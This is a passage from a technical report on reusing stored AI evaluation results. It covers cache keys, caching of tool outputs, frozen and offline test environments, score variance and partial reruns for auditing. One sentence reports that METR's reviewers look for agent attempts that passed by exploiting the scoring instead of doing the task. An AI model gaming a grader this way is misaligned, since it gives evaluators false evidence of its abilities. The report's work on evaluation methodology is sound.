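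Recording the version does not by itself prevent false hits. If the provider reveals the version only in its response, ForkSCOPE cannot compare it during the lookup, and an old response will still match after the alias moves. But before reusing A's stored responses, B could make one fresh call and check whether it returns the recorded version.

Balaji and colleagues also measured how much variation the cache had hidden. They repeated the stage that finds forks ten times with its inputs frozen, at about $36 per run. The number of forks ranged from roughly 281 to 317, whereas a rerun from the cache always gives 317. The common forks were much more stable. When they rebuilt the whole map with an empty cache, all 40 forks that had appeared in more than ten analyses came out the same.

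### Keeping individual outcomes as well as totals

Suppose the maintainers of A's benchmark find that eight tasks are faulty and remove them. If A has kept all 100 verdicts, it can drop those eight and recalculate the score. If it has kept only the total, it knows only that the model passed between 54 and 62 of the remaining 92 tasks, so the new score could be from 58.7% to 67.4%.

The evaluation organisation METR benefited from keeping individual outcomes in March 2026, when it corrected its estimates of time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR has each model attempt about 230 tasks several times and scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve:

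*P*(success) = *σ*(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *σ* converts the result into a probability.

METR (2026) explains that the fitting program had mistakenly penalised large values of *β*, which made the curves too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve tends to reach 50% at a longer task length. Correcting the mistake on 3 March lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

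METR almost certainly reused its existing runs for the correction, though it does not say so explicitly. The change affected only the curve, and the corrected results include o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4. METR (2026) noted in its January announcement of a new task suite that it had run both models before they were deprecated.

METR also used the stored outcomes to test other assumptions without rerunning any model. It tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates. When it excluded publicly available tasks, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data and analysis code, so outsiders can repeat such calculations.

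The January update was different because METR added 73 tasks, revised others and moved to a new harness. METR needed new runs because old attempts could not show how a model would do on the new tasks. It produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. For 13 of the revised tasks, METR had changed only its estimate of how long a person needs to complete them. This change alone would not have required new runs, because the estimate affects the curve but not the model's attempt.

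Recording only the verdict is not always enough, because a pass does not show how the agent obtained it. METR's reviewers need the trajectory to find attempts in which an agent passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and they change the score where necessary.

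## Storing tool outputs and freezing the environment

Laboratory A's three keys cover model responses, trajectories and verdicts, but not tool outputs, so the harness has to run every command even when the cache supplies every response. Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026) found in *TVCACHE* that waiting for tools took 7 to 43 percent of an attempt's time on average, depending on the kind of task.

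Tool outputs are harder to reuse than answers to questions. A question-answering system can usually treat the question as the whole input, but an agent's earlier calls change the files that its later calls read, so the same call with the same arguments can return different output.

### One command with two outputs

Suppose that in one of A's tasks the file price.py rounds prices wrongly, and two attempts go as follows:

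| Step | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Print price.py | Print price.py |
| 2 | Run the tests: 2 of 10 fail | Correct the rounding in price.py |
| 3 | | Run the tests: all 10 pass |

Both sequences end with the same test command. If the cache compares only the command, it stores "2 of 10 fail" during the first attempt and returns it in the second, after the model has repaired the file. The model will probably conclude that its repair failed and change the code again. The harness's final tests will then correctly grade a program that the model would not have written without the false hit.

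The same tool call can also require different outputs in different tasks. In one of Kumar and colleagues' benchmarks, agents answer questions about videos, and agents working on different videos can make identical requests for captions. A cache that compared only the requests would give one agent the captions from another agent's video.

### Matching the sequence of calls

TVCACHE is a cache for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task many times and training rewards the successful attempts. Attempts at the same task often begin with the same commands. This would also happen in an evaluation with several attempts per task.

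TVCACHE reuses a tool output only when the sandbox is in the same state as when the tool produced that output. Comparing whole sandboxes would take too much memory, so TVCACHE compares the histories of tool calls. If two attempts start from the same sandbox and make the same calls in the same order, it treats their sandboxes as identical.

TVCACHE keeps a graph of these histories for each task. Each node holds a call with its arguments, the output, and sometimes a snapshot of the sandbox just after the call. In the example above, it works like this:

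1. The graph is empty when the first attempt begins. TVCACHE runs both commands and adds a node for printing the file, followed by one for the failing tests.
2. The second attempt prints the file. The graph already has this call at the start, so TVCACHE returns the stored text.
3. The second attempt edits the file. No stored history continues this way, so the lookup misses. TVCACHE finds the longest stored history that matches, which is the print command alone. If that node has a snapshot, TVCACHE copies it and runs the edit in the copy. Otherwise it starts a clean sandbox and runs both commands.
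4. The second attempt runs the tests. The graph has a test result after printing, but none after printing and editing, so TVCACHE runs the tests and stores "all 10 pass" in a new node.
5. If a third attempt prints the file, makes the same edit and runs the tests, it gets all three outputs from the graph.

TVCACHE saves a snapshot only if repeating the call would take longer than saving and restoring the sandbox, so it saves one after a long compilation but not after reading a small file. *BunshinRL* (2026) describes another training system that uses the same matching rule and stores only what each call changes in the workspace.

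Strict matching causes some unnecessary misses. An agent that lists a folder before running the tests has a different history from one that doesn't, even though the files are the same. Developers can therefore mark tools that never change the sandbox, and TVCACHE ignores those calls when it compares histories. In the video benchmark, only loading and preprocessing a video change the sandbox, so two agents that ask the same questions in a different order can share the answers. By default, TVCACHE assumes every call changes the sandbox. This is the safe choice for a command line, because wrongly marking a tool as one that never changes the sandbox would cause false hits.

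### Where the savings come from

| Type of task | Average hit rate | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Command line, easy | 20.2% and 25.3% for two models | Median time per call fell from 8.67 to 1.40 seconds and from 8.07 to 2.35 |
| Command line, medium | 14.2% and 16.7% | Median time per call fell from 18.68 to 2.70 seconds and from 36.23 to 6.53 |
| Database queries | 33.1% | A hit took 6.5 milliseconds instead of 56.6 |
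| Questions about videos | 64.3% | Tools that call OpenAI's models used a third as many tokens |

The hit rates cannot explain the savings on the command-line tasks. If only 14 percent of calls are hits, the median call is a miss, yet the median call time fell by a factor of almost seven. Kumar and colleagues found that most of the gain came from preparing containers in advance, which removes start-up time from each attempt. An evaluator could also prepare containers in advance without reusing any outputs.

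The reported speedup on database queries is too high. The paper gives an expected speedup of 2.9 times, roughly the speedup of a cache hit multiplied by the hit rate. But two-thirds of the queries still take the full time, so the average falls from 56.6 to about 40 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.4 times.

To check correctness, Kumar and colleagues compared training with and without the cache, and the models' rewards rose along similar curves. This comparison would probably reveal frequent errors but not an occasional false hit.

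### What the history leaves out

TVCACHE's guarantee assumes that a tool's output depends only on the sandbox and the arguments. A command that reads the clock, a web page or a package index breaks this assumption. If one agent installs the newest version of a library in March and another makes the same calls in May, TVCACHE gives the second agent the output from March and a sandbox with the old version of the library.

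Tool outputs also depend on the starting sandbox. Each graph belongs to a task, so pointing the image tag to a different image would cause false hits here too, unless A started a new graph for each image digest.

Snapshots can also be incomplete. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for managing agents' state, counts files, running processes and outside services as part of the environment. For the command-line tasks, TVCACHE uses Docker's commit function, which saves the container's files, and separately restores the environment variables and working folder. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that snapshots of files alone lose the memory of running processes. Suppose an agent starts a web server and compiles a program, and TVCACHE then saves a snapshot. A later attempt that continues from the snapshot will have the compiled program but no server, so tests that need the server will fail.

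### Expiry times by type of request

*ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache for assistants that look up things like weather, films and maps. The cache key contains only the tool's name and arguments. A language model classifies each request as informational or a command, such as sending a message, and suggests how long the result will stay valid. The default times are 60 seconds for live data, 5 minutes for computed results and an hour for settled facts. The cache never stores the results of commands, because returning an old "message sent" would leave the new message unsent. It also doesn't store results that stay valid for 60 seconds or less.

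On a film recommendation task, ToolCaching answered 51 percent of calls from its cache when the cache was large enough to hold everything, and the average response time fell from 16.2 to 10.7 seconds. Zhai and colleagues checked the language model's labels on 50 requests and found that the type was right for 49 and the expiry time for 46. If the request with the wrong type was a command labelled as informational, ToolCaching could later report an action that it had not carried out.

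ToolCaching has no information about the sandbox. If it classified A's test command as a computation, an agent that edited its code and reran the tests within five minutes would get the old failures from the cache. The table below shows how each cache should respond to four changes, judging by its published rules.

| What changed after the cache stored the output | TVCACHE | ToolCaching |
|---|---|---|
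| The agent edited a file that the command reads | Miss | False hit until the entry expires |
| A web page that the command fetches | False hit | False hit until the entry expires |
| The container image, under the same name | False hit if A keeps the graph | False hit until the entry expires |
| Nothing relevant, but the agent ran a harmless extra command first | Miss, unless a developer has marked the tool as harmless | Hit |

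A cache could use both rules, matching histories for commands inside the sandbox and setting expiry times for lookups outside it. It should never store the results of calls that act on the outside world.

A also needs to know which calls a replay executes. *NovaFabric* (2026) tested a replay mode on ten recorded runs, and none of the replays called a model. But the mode replaced only the model responses, so the tool calls still went to the live environment. In a further test, the replay tried to connect to the server named in the recording. Live tool calls are harmless for A's coding tasks, whose commands run in a closed container, but if an agent can send email, this kind of replay could send every message again.

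### Live tools and replayed tools

An evaluator can avoid expiry times by freezing the environment, so that every model gets the same stored answers. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, queries real flight, train and map services only while its developers fill the cache. During an evaluation, it uses each tool call's arguments to look up the answer in the cache.

Different tools need different kinds of freezing, and *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents* (2026) describes three. For records that no longer change, the evaluator sets the clock to the date of the task. For information about the present, the evaluator stores the tool's answer. If the agent changes data, the evaluator prepares the starting data and checks the resulting data afterwards. A call to a tool outside the frozen set reaches the live system without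 warning, and the result looks like an ordinary wrong answer.

If a service saves changes late, a scorer that checks too early can miss a change that the agent made correctly. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) repeats a fixed series of tool calls against a service that takes up to a quarter of a second to save a change, varying when the scorer checks the service and whether the service resets between runs. A should therefore record both settings.

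*MapSatisfyBench* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares frozen tools with live ones. The benchmark tests assistants for a map service and has 22 tools, such as route planning. For the frozen tools, a replay system first looks for a stored response that matches the call exactly, then for one to a similar request. If it finds neither, a language model makes up a response. The comparison covered two models on 100 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

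| Measure | GPT-5.3: replay minus live | Qwen3.6-plus: replay minus live |
|---|---|---|
| Stated requests met | +1.3 points | +0.9 points |
| Unstated needs met | −1.7 | +1.0 |
| Right tools chosen | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| Facts supported by tool outputs | +2.4 | −2.8 |
| Efficiency in number of turns | +0.9 | −0.7 |

The models scored higher with replayed tools than with live ones in seven of the ten comparisons. Bai and colleagues attribute this to cleaner responses, because live services sometimes return empty or incomplete results. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They also report no significance test, and differences of one to three points on 100 tasks could easily be due to chance. Qwen3.6-plus beat GPT-5.3 on four of the five measures in both modes. On the fifth, efficiency, it was slightly ahead with live tools and slightly behind with replayed ones.

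If the explanation is right, a replayed score overstates how well an agent would do with real services that sometimes fail. Replay may also favour models whose requests resemble those in the store. A model that phrases its searches differently is more likely to get an approximate or invented response. Invented responses may also differ between runs, because the language model that generates them samples at random. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends stating the environment policy with every claim and treating controlled and live evaluations as complementary evidence. A should therefore label any replayed score it publishes as replayed.

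### Running the tests offline

Evaluators may switch off the network during tests so that published fixes and changes to downloads don't affect the verdicts. They can check the offline environment by confirming that the reference patch, which is the benchmark's own solution, passes and that an empty patch fails. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether an environment that passes this check can still reject other patches that the benchmark had accepted.

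Their first study used version 1 of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks from real projects. Its official verdicts come from tests with network access, but its software has an offline option. The researchers drew 120 tasks, with up to four accepted patches by AI models for each, and ran the tests in three setups:

- The baseline imitated network access. The container had no connection, but it had a local copy of the Go modules (packages for the Go programming language) that the patch's tests requested.
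- The offline setup had only what came in the task's container image.
- The restored setup had the image and the patch's own modules. It left out other versions of the project under repair, because a later one could contain the fix.

Each patch ran three times in each setup. The researchers counted a patch as lost only if it failed all three offline runs, the offline logs showed a network error, and it passed all three restored runs. They included a patch only if it passed all its baseline runs and its task passed the check with the reference and empty patches. They set these rules and a 3 percent threshold for the loss rate in advance.

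Of the 312 patches drawn, 281 met the conditions, and the offline option rejected none of them. But 222 of these were in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, where the three setups were identical, so no loss could have appeared there. The offline option changed what was available to the tests only for the 59 Go patches, which came from 25 tasks. Finding no losses among 59 patches does not rule out a true loss rate of 3 percent.

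The conditions may also have removed some of the patches most at risk. The study left out 11 patches because they did not pass all their baseline runs, which could happen if a patch needed something the imitated network lacked. Counting all 11 as losses would give a weighted rate of 3.9 percent. On one Go task, the reference patch failed offline because its downloads failed. The study excluded that task, but an evaluator who ran the whole benchmark offline could mark correct patches for it as wrong.

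Ding and colleagues then tested the next 63 Go tasks and counted a patch as rejected if it failed any offline run. Two patches, on different tasks, each failed one run. On one of those tasks, the reference patch also failed a baseline run, which made the extension inconclusive under the rules set in advance. All three failures showed the same crash in Teleport, the project both tasks came from. Because the crash also happened in the baseline, missing modules cannot fully explain it.

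These results apply to version 1. The maintainers released version 2 in September 2026, and its tests run with network access.

### A module cache built from the reference solution

Lego-RL, a system for training coding agents, deals with failed downloads by caching the modules that the reference solution needs. Ding and colleagues reconstructed this kind of cache by applying the reference patch, running the Go commands that list and download its modules, and storing everything those commands requested.

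On the 11 tasks tested in which the reference patch changes a module's version, the patch failed on 8 with the offline option alone and passed on all 11 with the cache. The usual check would therefore have approved the cache.

The researchers then tested 15 other accepted patches from seven of these tasks. Six of them, from four models and across three tasks, failed all three runs with the cache. All six passed every run once the researchers added the patches' own modules.

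One of the three tasks came from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Three models wrote patches that each added a version of semver, a library for comparing version numbers. The reference solution uses neither of the two versions they chose, so the cache did not contain them. A missing module can make the build fail, and the patch then gets the same verdict as a wrong repair.

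An environment frozen around one correct solution can therefore cause another correct solution to fail, a limit that Lego-RL's documentation acknowledges. The errors are systematic because they affect solutions that need different packages from the reference solution.

The researchers chose these 11 tasks because they expected the problem there, so six out of 15 is not an estimate of how often it happens. The main study and its extension included five more tasks of the same kind, and the cache rejected no accepted patches on them. "Accepted" means only that a patch passed the benchmark's tests, which might miss some faults.

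### Allowing for other solutions

Suppose laboratory A's image contains only the packages that the reference repairs need. A's model usually uses those packages, but laboratory B's model usually uses others. B's model could then score lower in A's image even if its repairs are equally good. Comparing keys would not reveal the problem because both laboratories used the same pinned image, and rerunning the evaluation would not reveal it because the verdicts would be the same each time.

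Before adopting an offline image, A can use it to rerun the tests on the 62 repairs that passed with network access. If a repair now fails, the log should show whether a package was missing. A should store "could not build" separately from "failed the tests", so that B can look for the same problem in its own results.

Testing old repairs protects only solutions that A has already seen. To allow for new ones, A can wait until the agent has finished, download the packages its repair declares, and then run the tests offline. As in the restored setup, A should leave out other versions of the project itself. The available packages now vary between repairs, so the verdict key should include their hashes.

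Ding and colleagues did not establish that this method prevents wrong patches from passing. One patch that the benchmark had rejected passed one of its three restored runs after failing all its other runs. An unstable test is the likely cause, because the restored setup had added no modules for this patch. Under the rules set in advance, the pass still counted against the method. A should therefore also run the tests on some of the 38 failed attempts, with each attempt's own packages added, to check that those attempts still fail.

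## What a reused result counts for in the statistics

Laboratory A's 62% comes from one attempt at each of its 100 tasks, and another run could have given a different score. If A loads the stored verdicts five times, it gets 62% every time. That agreement gives no information about how reliably the model scores 62%, because all five readings come from the same attempts.

### The variance of a score

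Suppose the model passes task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. One verdict, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, has a variance of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). This is zero if the model always passes or always fails, and highest, at 0.25, if it passes half the time. Averaging *k* independent attempts divides the variance by *k*, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains. The score is the sum over all *N* tasks divided by *N*, so its variance is

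Var(score) = (1/*N*²) × Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*k*

Suppose A's model always passes 42 of the 100 tasks, always fails 18 and passes the other 40 half the time. Its expected score is 42 + 20 = 62%. Only the 40 uncertain tasks add variance. With one attempt at each task, the variance is 40 × 0.25/100² = 0.001, so the standard deviation is √0.001, or 3.2 points. About one run in five would score 59% or less. With five independent attempts at each task, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 points.

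Reading one stored attempt five times leaves *k* at 1 and the standard deviation at 3.2 points. If A enters *k* = 5 in the formula, it will report a standard deviation less than half the true size. If A estimates the variance from the spread among the five readings, it will get zero.

A also cannot calculate the 3.2 points from its 100 stored verdicts, because a single pass does not show whether the model always passes that task. It can only calculate an upper limit, which for a score of 62% on 100 tasks is √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or 4.9 points.

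This variance measures how much the results would vary if A repeated the same 100 tasks. A claim about coding ability in general has a second source of error, since another 100 tasks might have been easier or harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two sources prediction noise and data noise. More attempts at the same tasks reduce only the prediction noise.

| What A has | Standard deviation on these tasks | Standard error for coding ability in general |
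|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 3.2 points | 4.9 points |
| Five independent attempts per task | 1.4 points | 3.9 points |
| One attempt per task, read five times | 3.2 points | 4.9 points |

For the general claim, Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then measuring the spread between questions. This method gives 4.9 points even if the five answers are copies, so it protects against this mistake. Treating all 500 verdicts as independent would give 2.2 points. Miller warns against this even when every answer is fresh, because answers to the same question are related.

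### Attempts that share a cause

The formula also assumes that chance affects each task separately. Wang notes that this holds when each question has its own random seed for sampling, but not when one cause affects many questions. The Python hash seed in Bounite and Iklassov's security benchmark is such a cause, because it could change the order of the tools throughout a run.

Suppose the load on the provider's servers moves A's expected score up or down by two points from day to day. This adds 2² = 4 to a variance that was 10, so the standard deviation of a single run rises from 3.2 to 3.7 points. If A makes all five attempts on one day, they share that day's load, so the variance of their mean is 2 + 4 = 6 and its standard deviation is 2.4 points instead of 1.4. Spreading the attempts over several days would reduce both parts of this variance.

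A should store each attempt's verdict separately because that gives a much better estimate of the prediction noise. Wang simulated 100 questions with five attempts at each and estimated the variance in two ways, from the five total scores and from the spread of the five answers to each question. The estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the other. However, the question-level estimate misses causes that affect many questions at once, so a large gap between the two estimates would be a reason to look for such a cause.

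### Why the repetition number belongs in the key

Five attempts at a task begin with identical requests. Unless the cache key includes a repetition number, the cache cannot distinguish a request for another attempt from a request for the stored one. UK AISI gives this as the reason for including the epoch number in Inspect's cache key, although users can leave the number out with the per_epoch setting.

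Other tools do not reuse sampled responses. lm-evaluation-harness' *LM Base Class* explains in a code comment that every repeat would otherwise be identical. lmms-eval's current cache doesn't reuse them either. This protects the statistics but saves nothing on sampled responses. If repeats are numbered, a later user can retrieve five stored attempts and still count them as five.

lm-evaluation-harness recognizes sampling by a flag called do_sample. Judging by the published code, a configuration that raises the temperature without setting the flag could cause a delayed error. The first run would look up all five repeats before calling the model, find nothing, and get five different answers. It would save each one over the last. A second run would then return the final answer five times. The two runs would have the same settings and the same number of verdicts, but only the first would contain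 five attempts.

Copies also distort measures of consistency. Pass@5 is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in five attempts, and pass^5 is the share it solves all five times. For A's model, the expected values are about 81% and 43%. With five copies of one attempt, both would equal the single-run score of 62%, and the model would look perfectly consistent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes another measure, the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0.58 for A's model and would be 1 for the copies.

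Attempts can also share only their opening steps. If A switches off per_epoch, a second attempt repeats the first until some tool output differs, perhaps because a command prints the time. If *ρ* is the correlation between the verdicts of any two attempts at a task, *k* attempts reduce the variance as much as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Five attempts with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7. A could estimate *ρ* only by comparing these attempts with fully independent ones.

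Repetition numbering must continue across runs and laboratories. If laboratory B requests repetitions 1 to 5 from laboratory A's store, it gets A's attempts, and a reader who averages the two laboratories' reports still has only five attempts per task. To add evidence, B has to run repetitions 6 to 10.

### The spread of real agent scores

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agent scores vary between runs. They tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds (simple harnesses), with each model at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

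The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. That gap tends to widen as researchers add runs, so the standard deviation is a better guide for someone with one stored score. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The invented example is realistic in this respect, because a benchmark of 500 tasks with the same mix as A's would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A's own standard deviation is larger because A has only 100 tasks.

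At temperature 0, the standard deviations were still 1.0 to 1.8 points. They were never lower than at the recommended temperature, and some were higher. But a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, so the increases may be due to chance. A cache that treats temperature 0 as deterministic, like lmms-eval's, would store one of several possible answers and return it on every later run, hiding the variation in the model's output.

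Temperature 0 can also change the score. In the researchers' scaffold, nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at 0. A laboratory that lowered the temperature to make its stored results more repeatable would be measuring a different setup. Miller advises against lowering it just to reduce variance, partly because this can turn prediction noise into data noise, which more attempts cannot reduce.

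For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, two attempts at the same task typically differed by the 5th token at the recommended temperature and by the 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of Qwen3-32B attempts, the first 93 tokens matched, but then one attempt searched a single file and the other searched a whole folder. The first put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the second passed. Attempts that share a stored opening lose this early variation.

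Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs each of two agents needs to show a real difference of *Δ* points. For a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the formula is

*n* ≥ 2 × (2.8 × *σ*/*Δ*)²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of a single run. At the median of 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent and a one-point difference takes 36. On A's benchmark, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, even a three-point difference would take 18.

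### A stored baseline against a fresh candidate

The formula assumes that both agents can be run as many times as needed. If A compares a new model with its stored 62%, the baseline has only one run. Further runs of the new model reduce its own error but leave the baseline's at 3.2 points, so even with many runs the new model would need a lead of about six points for significance at the 5 percent level.

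Comparisons with the same baseline run also share that run's error. If A's March run had happened to score 59%, ten later models with the same true ability as A would each appear three points better on average. These apparent improvements could look like strong evidence even though they all depend on one low score.

More attempts don't help at all with changes in the environment. Suppose A runs its new model in May with a new container image and a higher memory limit. The expected difference from the March baseline has two parts:

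(new model, May − old model, March) = (new model, May − old model, May) + (old model, May − old model, March)

The first part is the improvement A wants to measure, and the second is the effect of everything that changed since March. If the new model's expected score is 66% and the old model's would now be 65%, the new model is one point better, but A will tend to report four. A three-point shift is plausible, since Anthropic found a six-point gap between its strictest and loosest memory settings. Averaging over many runs would only make the four-point difference look more certain.

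A has four ways to make the comparison:

| Design | Attempts needed | What can still distort the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stored baseline, new model run now | 100 | Every change since March, and chance |
| Stored baseline, new model run in the March environment | 100 | Anything missing from the run record, changes at the provider, and chance |
| Stored baseline, new model run now, old model rerun on 20 tasks | 120 | A very uncertain estimate of the change since March, and chance |
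| Both models run now | 200 | Chance |

A can rerun the old model on a small set of tasks and subtract its March score on those tasks from the new one to estimate the second part of the difference. With 20 tasks in the same mix as the benchmark, this estimate has a standard deviation of 10 points, because chance affects both the stored attempts and the new ones. The estimate could reveal that the new image had broken the harness, but it is too noisy to correct for a shift of three points.

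A bridge is more sensitive if A already has several attempts at each task and picks tasks on which the verdict never varied. Those verdicts will rarely differ by chance on a rerun, so even one or two that do are a warning. Such a bridge can detect a change but doesn't measure its effect on the total, because tasks whose verdicts did vary may respond differently.

The cleanest design is to run both models now, alternating between them so that busy hours at the provider affect both about equally. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, A cannot do this or build a bridge. The best remaining option is to run the new model in the March environment, if A kept the image and recorded the limits.

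Whichever design A uses, it can compare the two models task by task. This paired comparison removes much of the data noise, because similar models tend to find the same tasks hard. On HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that the smallest significant difference between typical models is 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Combining pairing with averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing also works with a stored baseline if A kept the individual verdicts, but it does not remove the effect of a changed environment.

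### Verdicts filled in from history

The method in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* fills in a question's usual verdict if the share of recent runs with the other verdict is within a set tolerance. The agent in the study answers data questions for tens of thousands of users a month, and a full run of its 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. The study used 574 past runs from 52 days, the first half for calibration and the second for testing.

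The method looks back over seven days and requires at least five earlier trials of a question before it fills in a verdict. The agent attempts the remaining questions, and the estimated score is

*ŝ* = (passes among the questions run + passes among the verdicts filled in) / *N*

The study compared this estimate with the score from the complete run. The table also shows the error from the simplest alternative, which is to run a random sample of about the same size and ignore history.

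| Tolerance | Questions run | Average error | Error of a random sample (share run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 0.81 points | 0.69 points (77.1%) |
| 0.03 | 69.1% | 1.54 | 0.93 (67.4%) |
| 0.07 | 57.6% | 2.48 | 1.18 (57.8%) |
| 0.17 | 38.7% | 4.62 | 1.79 (38.5%) |
| 0.30 | 20.3% | 7.36 | 2.94 (19.3%) |

The random sample was more accurate at every level, even though it used less information. A likely reason is that the other method rounds each pass rate to 0 or 100 percent. It counts a question the agent passes 80 percent of the time as a certain pass, which adds 0.2 of a question to the expected total. It counts a question the agent passes 20 percent of the time as a certain failure, which subtracts the same amount. These errors cancel only if the two kinds of question are balanced, whereas a random sample has no such bias.

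The method was much better at ranking runs. When only 20.3 percent of the questions were run, its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from complete runs, compared with 0.91 for the random sample. At the strictest tolerance, the correlation was 0.997. Rounding would also explain why the ranking was accurate, because a bias that is similar in every run changes the scores but not their order. A laboratory could therefore use the method to choose which versions to examine further, but it shouldn't publish the estimated score as a measured one.

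Five trials also give only weak evidence that a verdict is stable. A task with a pass probability of one half gives five identical verdicts 1 time in 16, so two or three of A's 40 uncertain tasks would look stable.

The greater danger is still a regression on a filled-in task, which more attempts at the other tasks do not reveal. Suppose A fills in the 60 tasks with constant verdicts, where a regression would be clearest, and runs the 40 uncertain ones five times. If an update has broken six of the filled-in passes, A will report a score that is six points too high, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A would also miss an improvement on the 18 tasks that always failed.

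How long the regression stays hidden depends on what A counts as a trial. If A counts only real attempts, the old ones leave the seven-day window, the questions stop being eligible, and A runs them again within about a week. If the program saves filled-in verdicts alongside real ones, it uses each prediction as evidence for the next, and the regression could stay hidden indefinitely. A should label every filled-in verdict and exclude it from the trial count.

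The study's error figures do not show how serious this would be in practice. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* tested the method on past runs of the benchmark, so real verdicts kept entering the history even for questions the method would have skipped. An evaluator who skips those questions would have fewer real verdicts in the history. The paper also did not measure how often the method misses a regression, though it warns that users need to monitor for outdated verdicts.

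For regular use, the agent's developers instead run a fixed set of questions that covers the range of difficulty. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.40 points. A fixed set can also miss a regression on a question outside it. But it includes easy questions that the agent normally passes, so a regression that affects many of them should lower the score.

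## Checking a stored result by running part of it again

Laboratory B, or an auditor who doubts laboratory A's 62%, can rerun part of the evaluation and check whether the verdicts match. Scoring is the cheapest part to repeat. If A kept the files its model produced on each task, B or the auditor can rerun the tests on those files without calling the model.

Repeating only the tests also makes a disagreement easier to interpret. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a small coding agent attempted the same 48 tasks twice with nothing changed between the runs, and 9 verdicts (18.75 percent) differed. A should expect similar variation. If its model has a 50 percent chance of passing each of 40 of the 100 tasks, two full runs will disagree on about 20 tasks even in identical setups. But when Ding and colleagues reran the tests on 1,929 stored patches, the verdict varied between ordinary runs for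 only two. A changed test verdict therefore usually has a cause that someone can look for.

This advantage shrinks when a model does the scoring. *Veritas* (2026), which audits the scoring programs of several benchmarks, found that the judge model in MCP-Atlas gave different verdicts on identical input for 72 of 500 tasks.

A rerun can also reproduce a wrong verdict. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests on patches that had passed the benchmark's smaller selection of tests, and found that 7.8 percent were incorrect. Those incorrect patches would normally pass again if the smaller selection were rerun.

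### The procedure

1. State the decision that the stored result has to support, and count how many verdicts would have to change to reverse it.
2. Set a tolerance, the highest rate of changed verdicts that the decision can bear.
3. List the exposed cases, whose inputs really differ under the change being tested, and draw from them at random.
4. Write down how to treat crashes, timeouts and flaky tasks (those whose verdict varies when nothing has changed).
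5. Run each case several times in fresh containers, including some runs with less processor time or memory.
6. Classify each disagreement as instability, a resource effect or drift.

A new machine may affect every case, but a change to one library can affect only the cases whose tests load it. A trace of the files each test opens can identify those cases.

The rerun must also grade the same thing as the original. Ding and colleagues replayed stored patches from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which removes changes to test files from each patch before grading it. Applying the patches as stored would have tested code the system never evaluated, so the researchers rebuilt that filter and compared the size and checksum of every filtered patch with the archive.

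Running the benchmark's reference solutions first can expose a broken environment. *One Run Is Not Enough* started from a public environment where the reference solution passed on only 37 of 129 tasks. An overly new version of the Starlette library caused 44 of the failures. Anyone who had rerun stored repairs there would have mistaken a package fault for a fault in many of the repairs.

### How many cases to run

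Suppose each exposed case has a probability *π* of losing its verdict, independently of the others. The probability that *n* cases all keep their verdicts is (1 − *π*)ⁿ. If no case fails, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *π* at which such a clean sample would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *π*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *π* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has suffered the harm researchers are looking for. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

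| Independent cases, none failed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 99 | 2.98% |
| 299 | 1.00% |

Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of cases a check needs. For a tolerance of 3 percent, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.97 = 98.4, so the check needs 99 cases. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) describes how nuclear safety analysts use 59 simulation runs for a similar reason, to be 95 percent confident that the worst run exceeds at least 95 percent of possible results.

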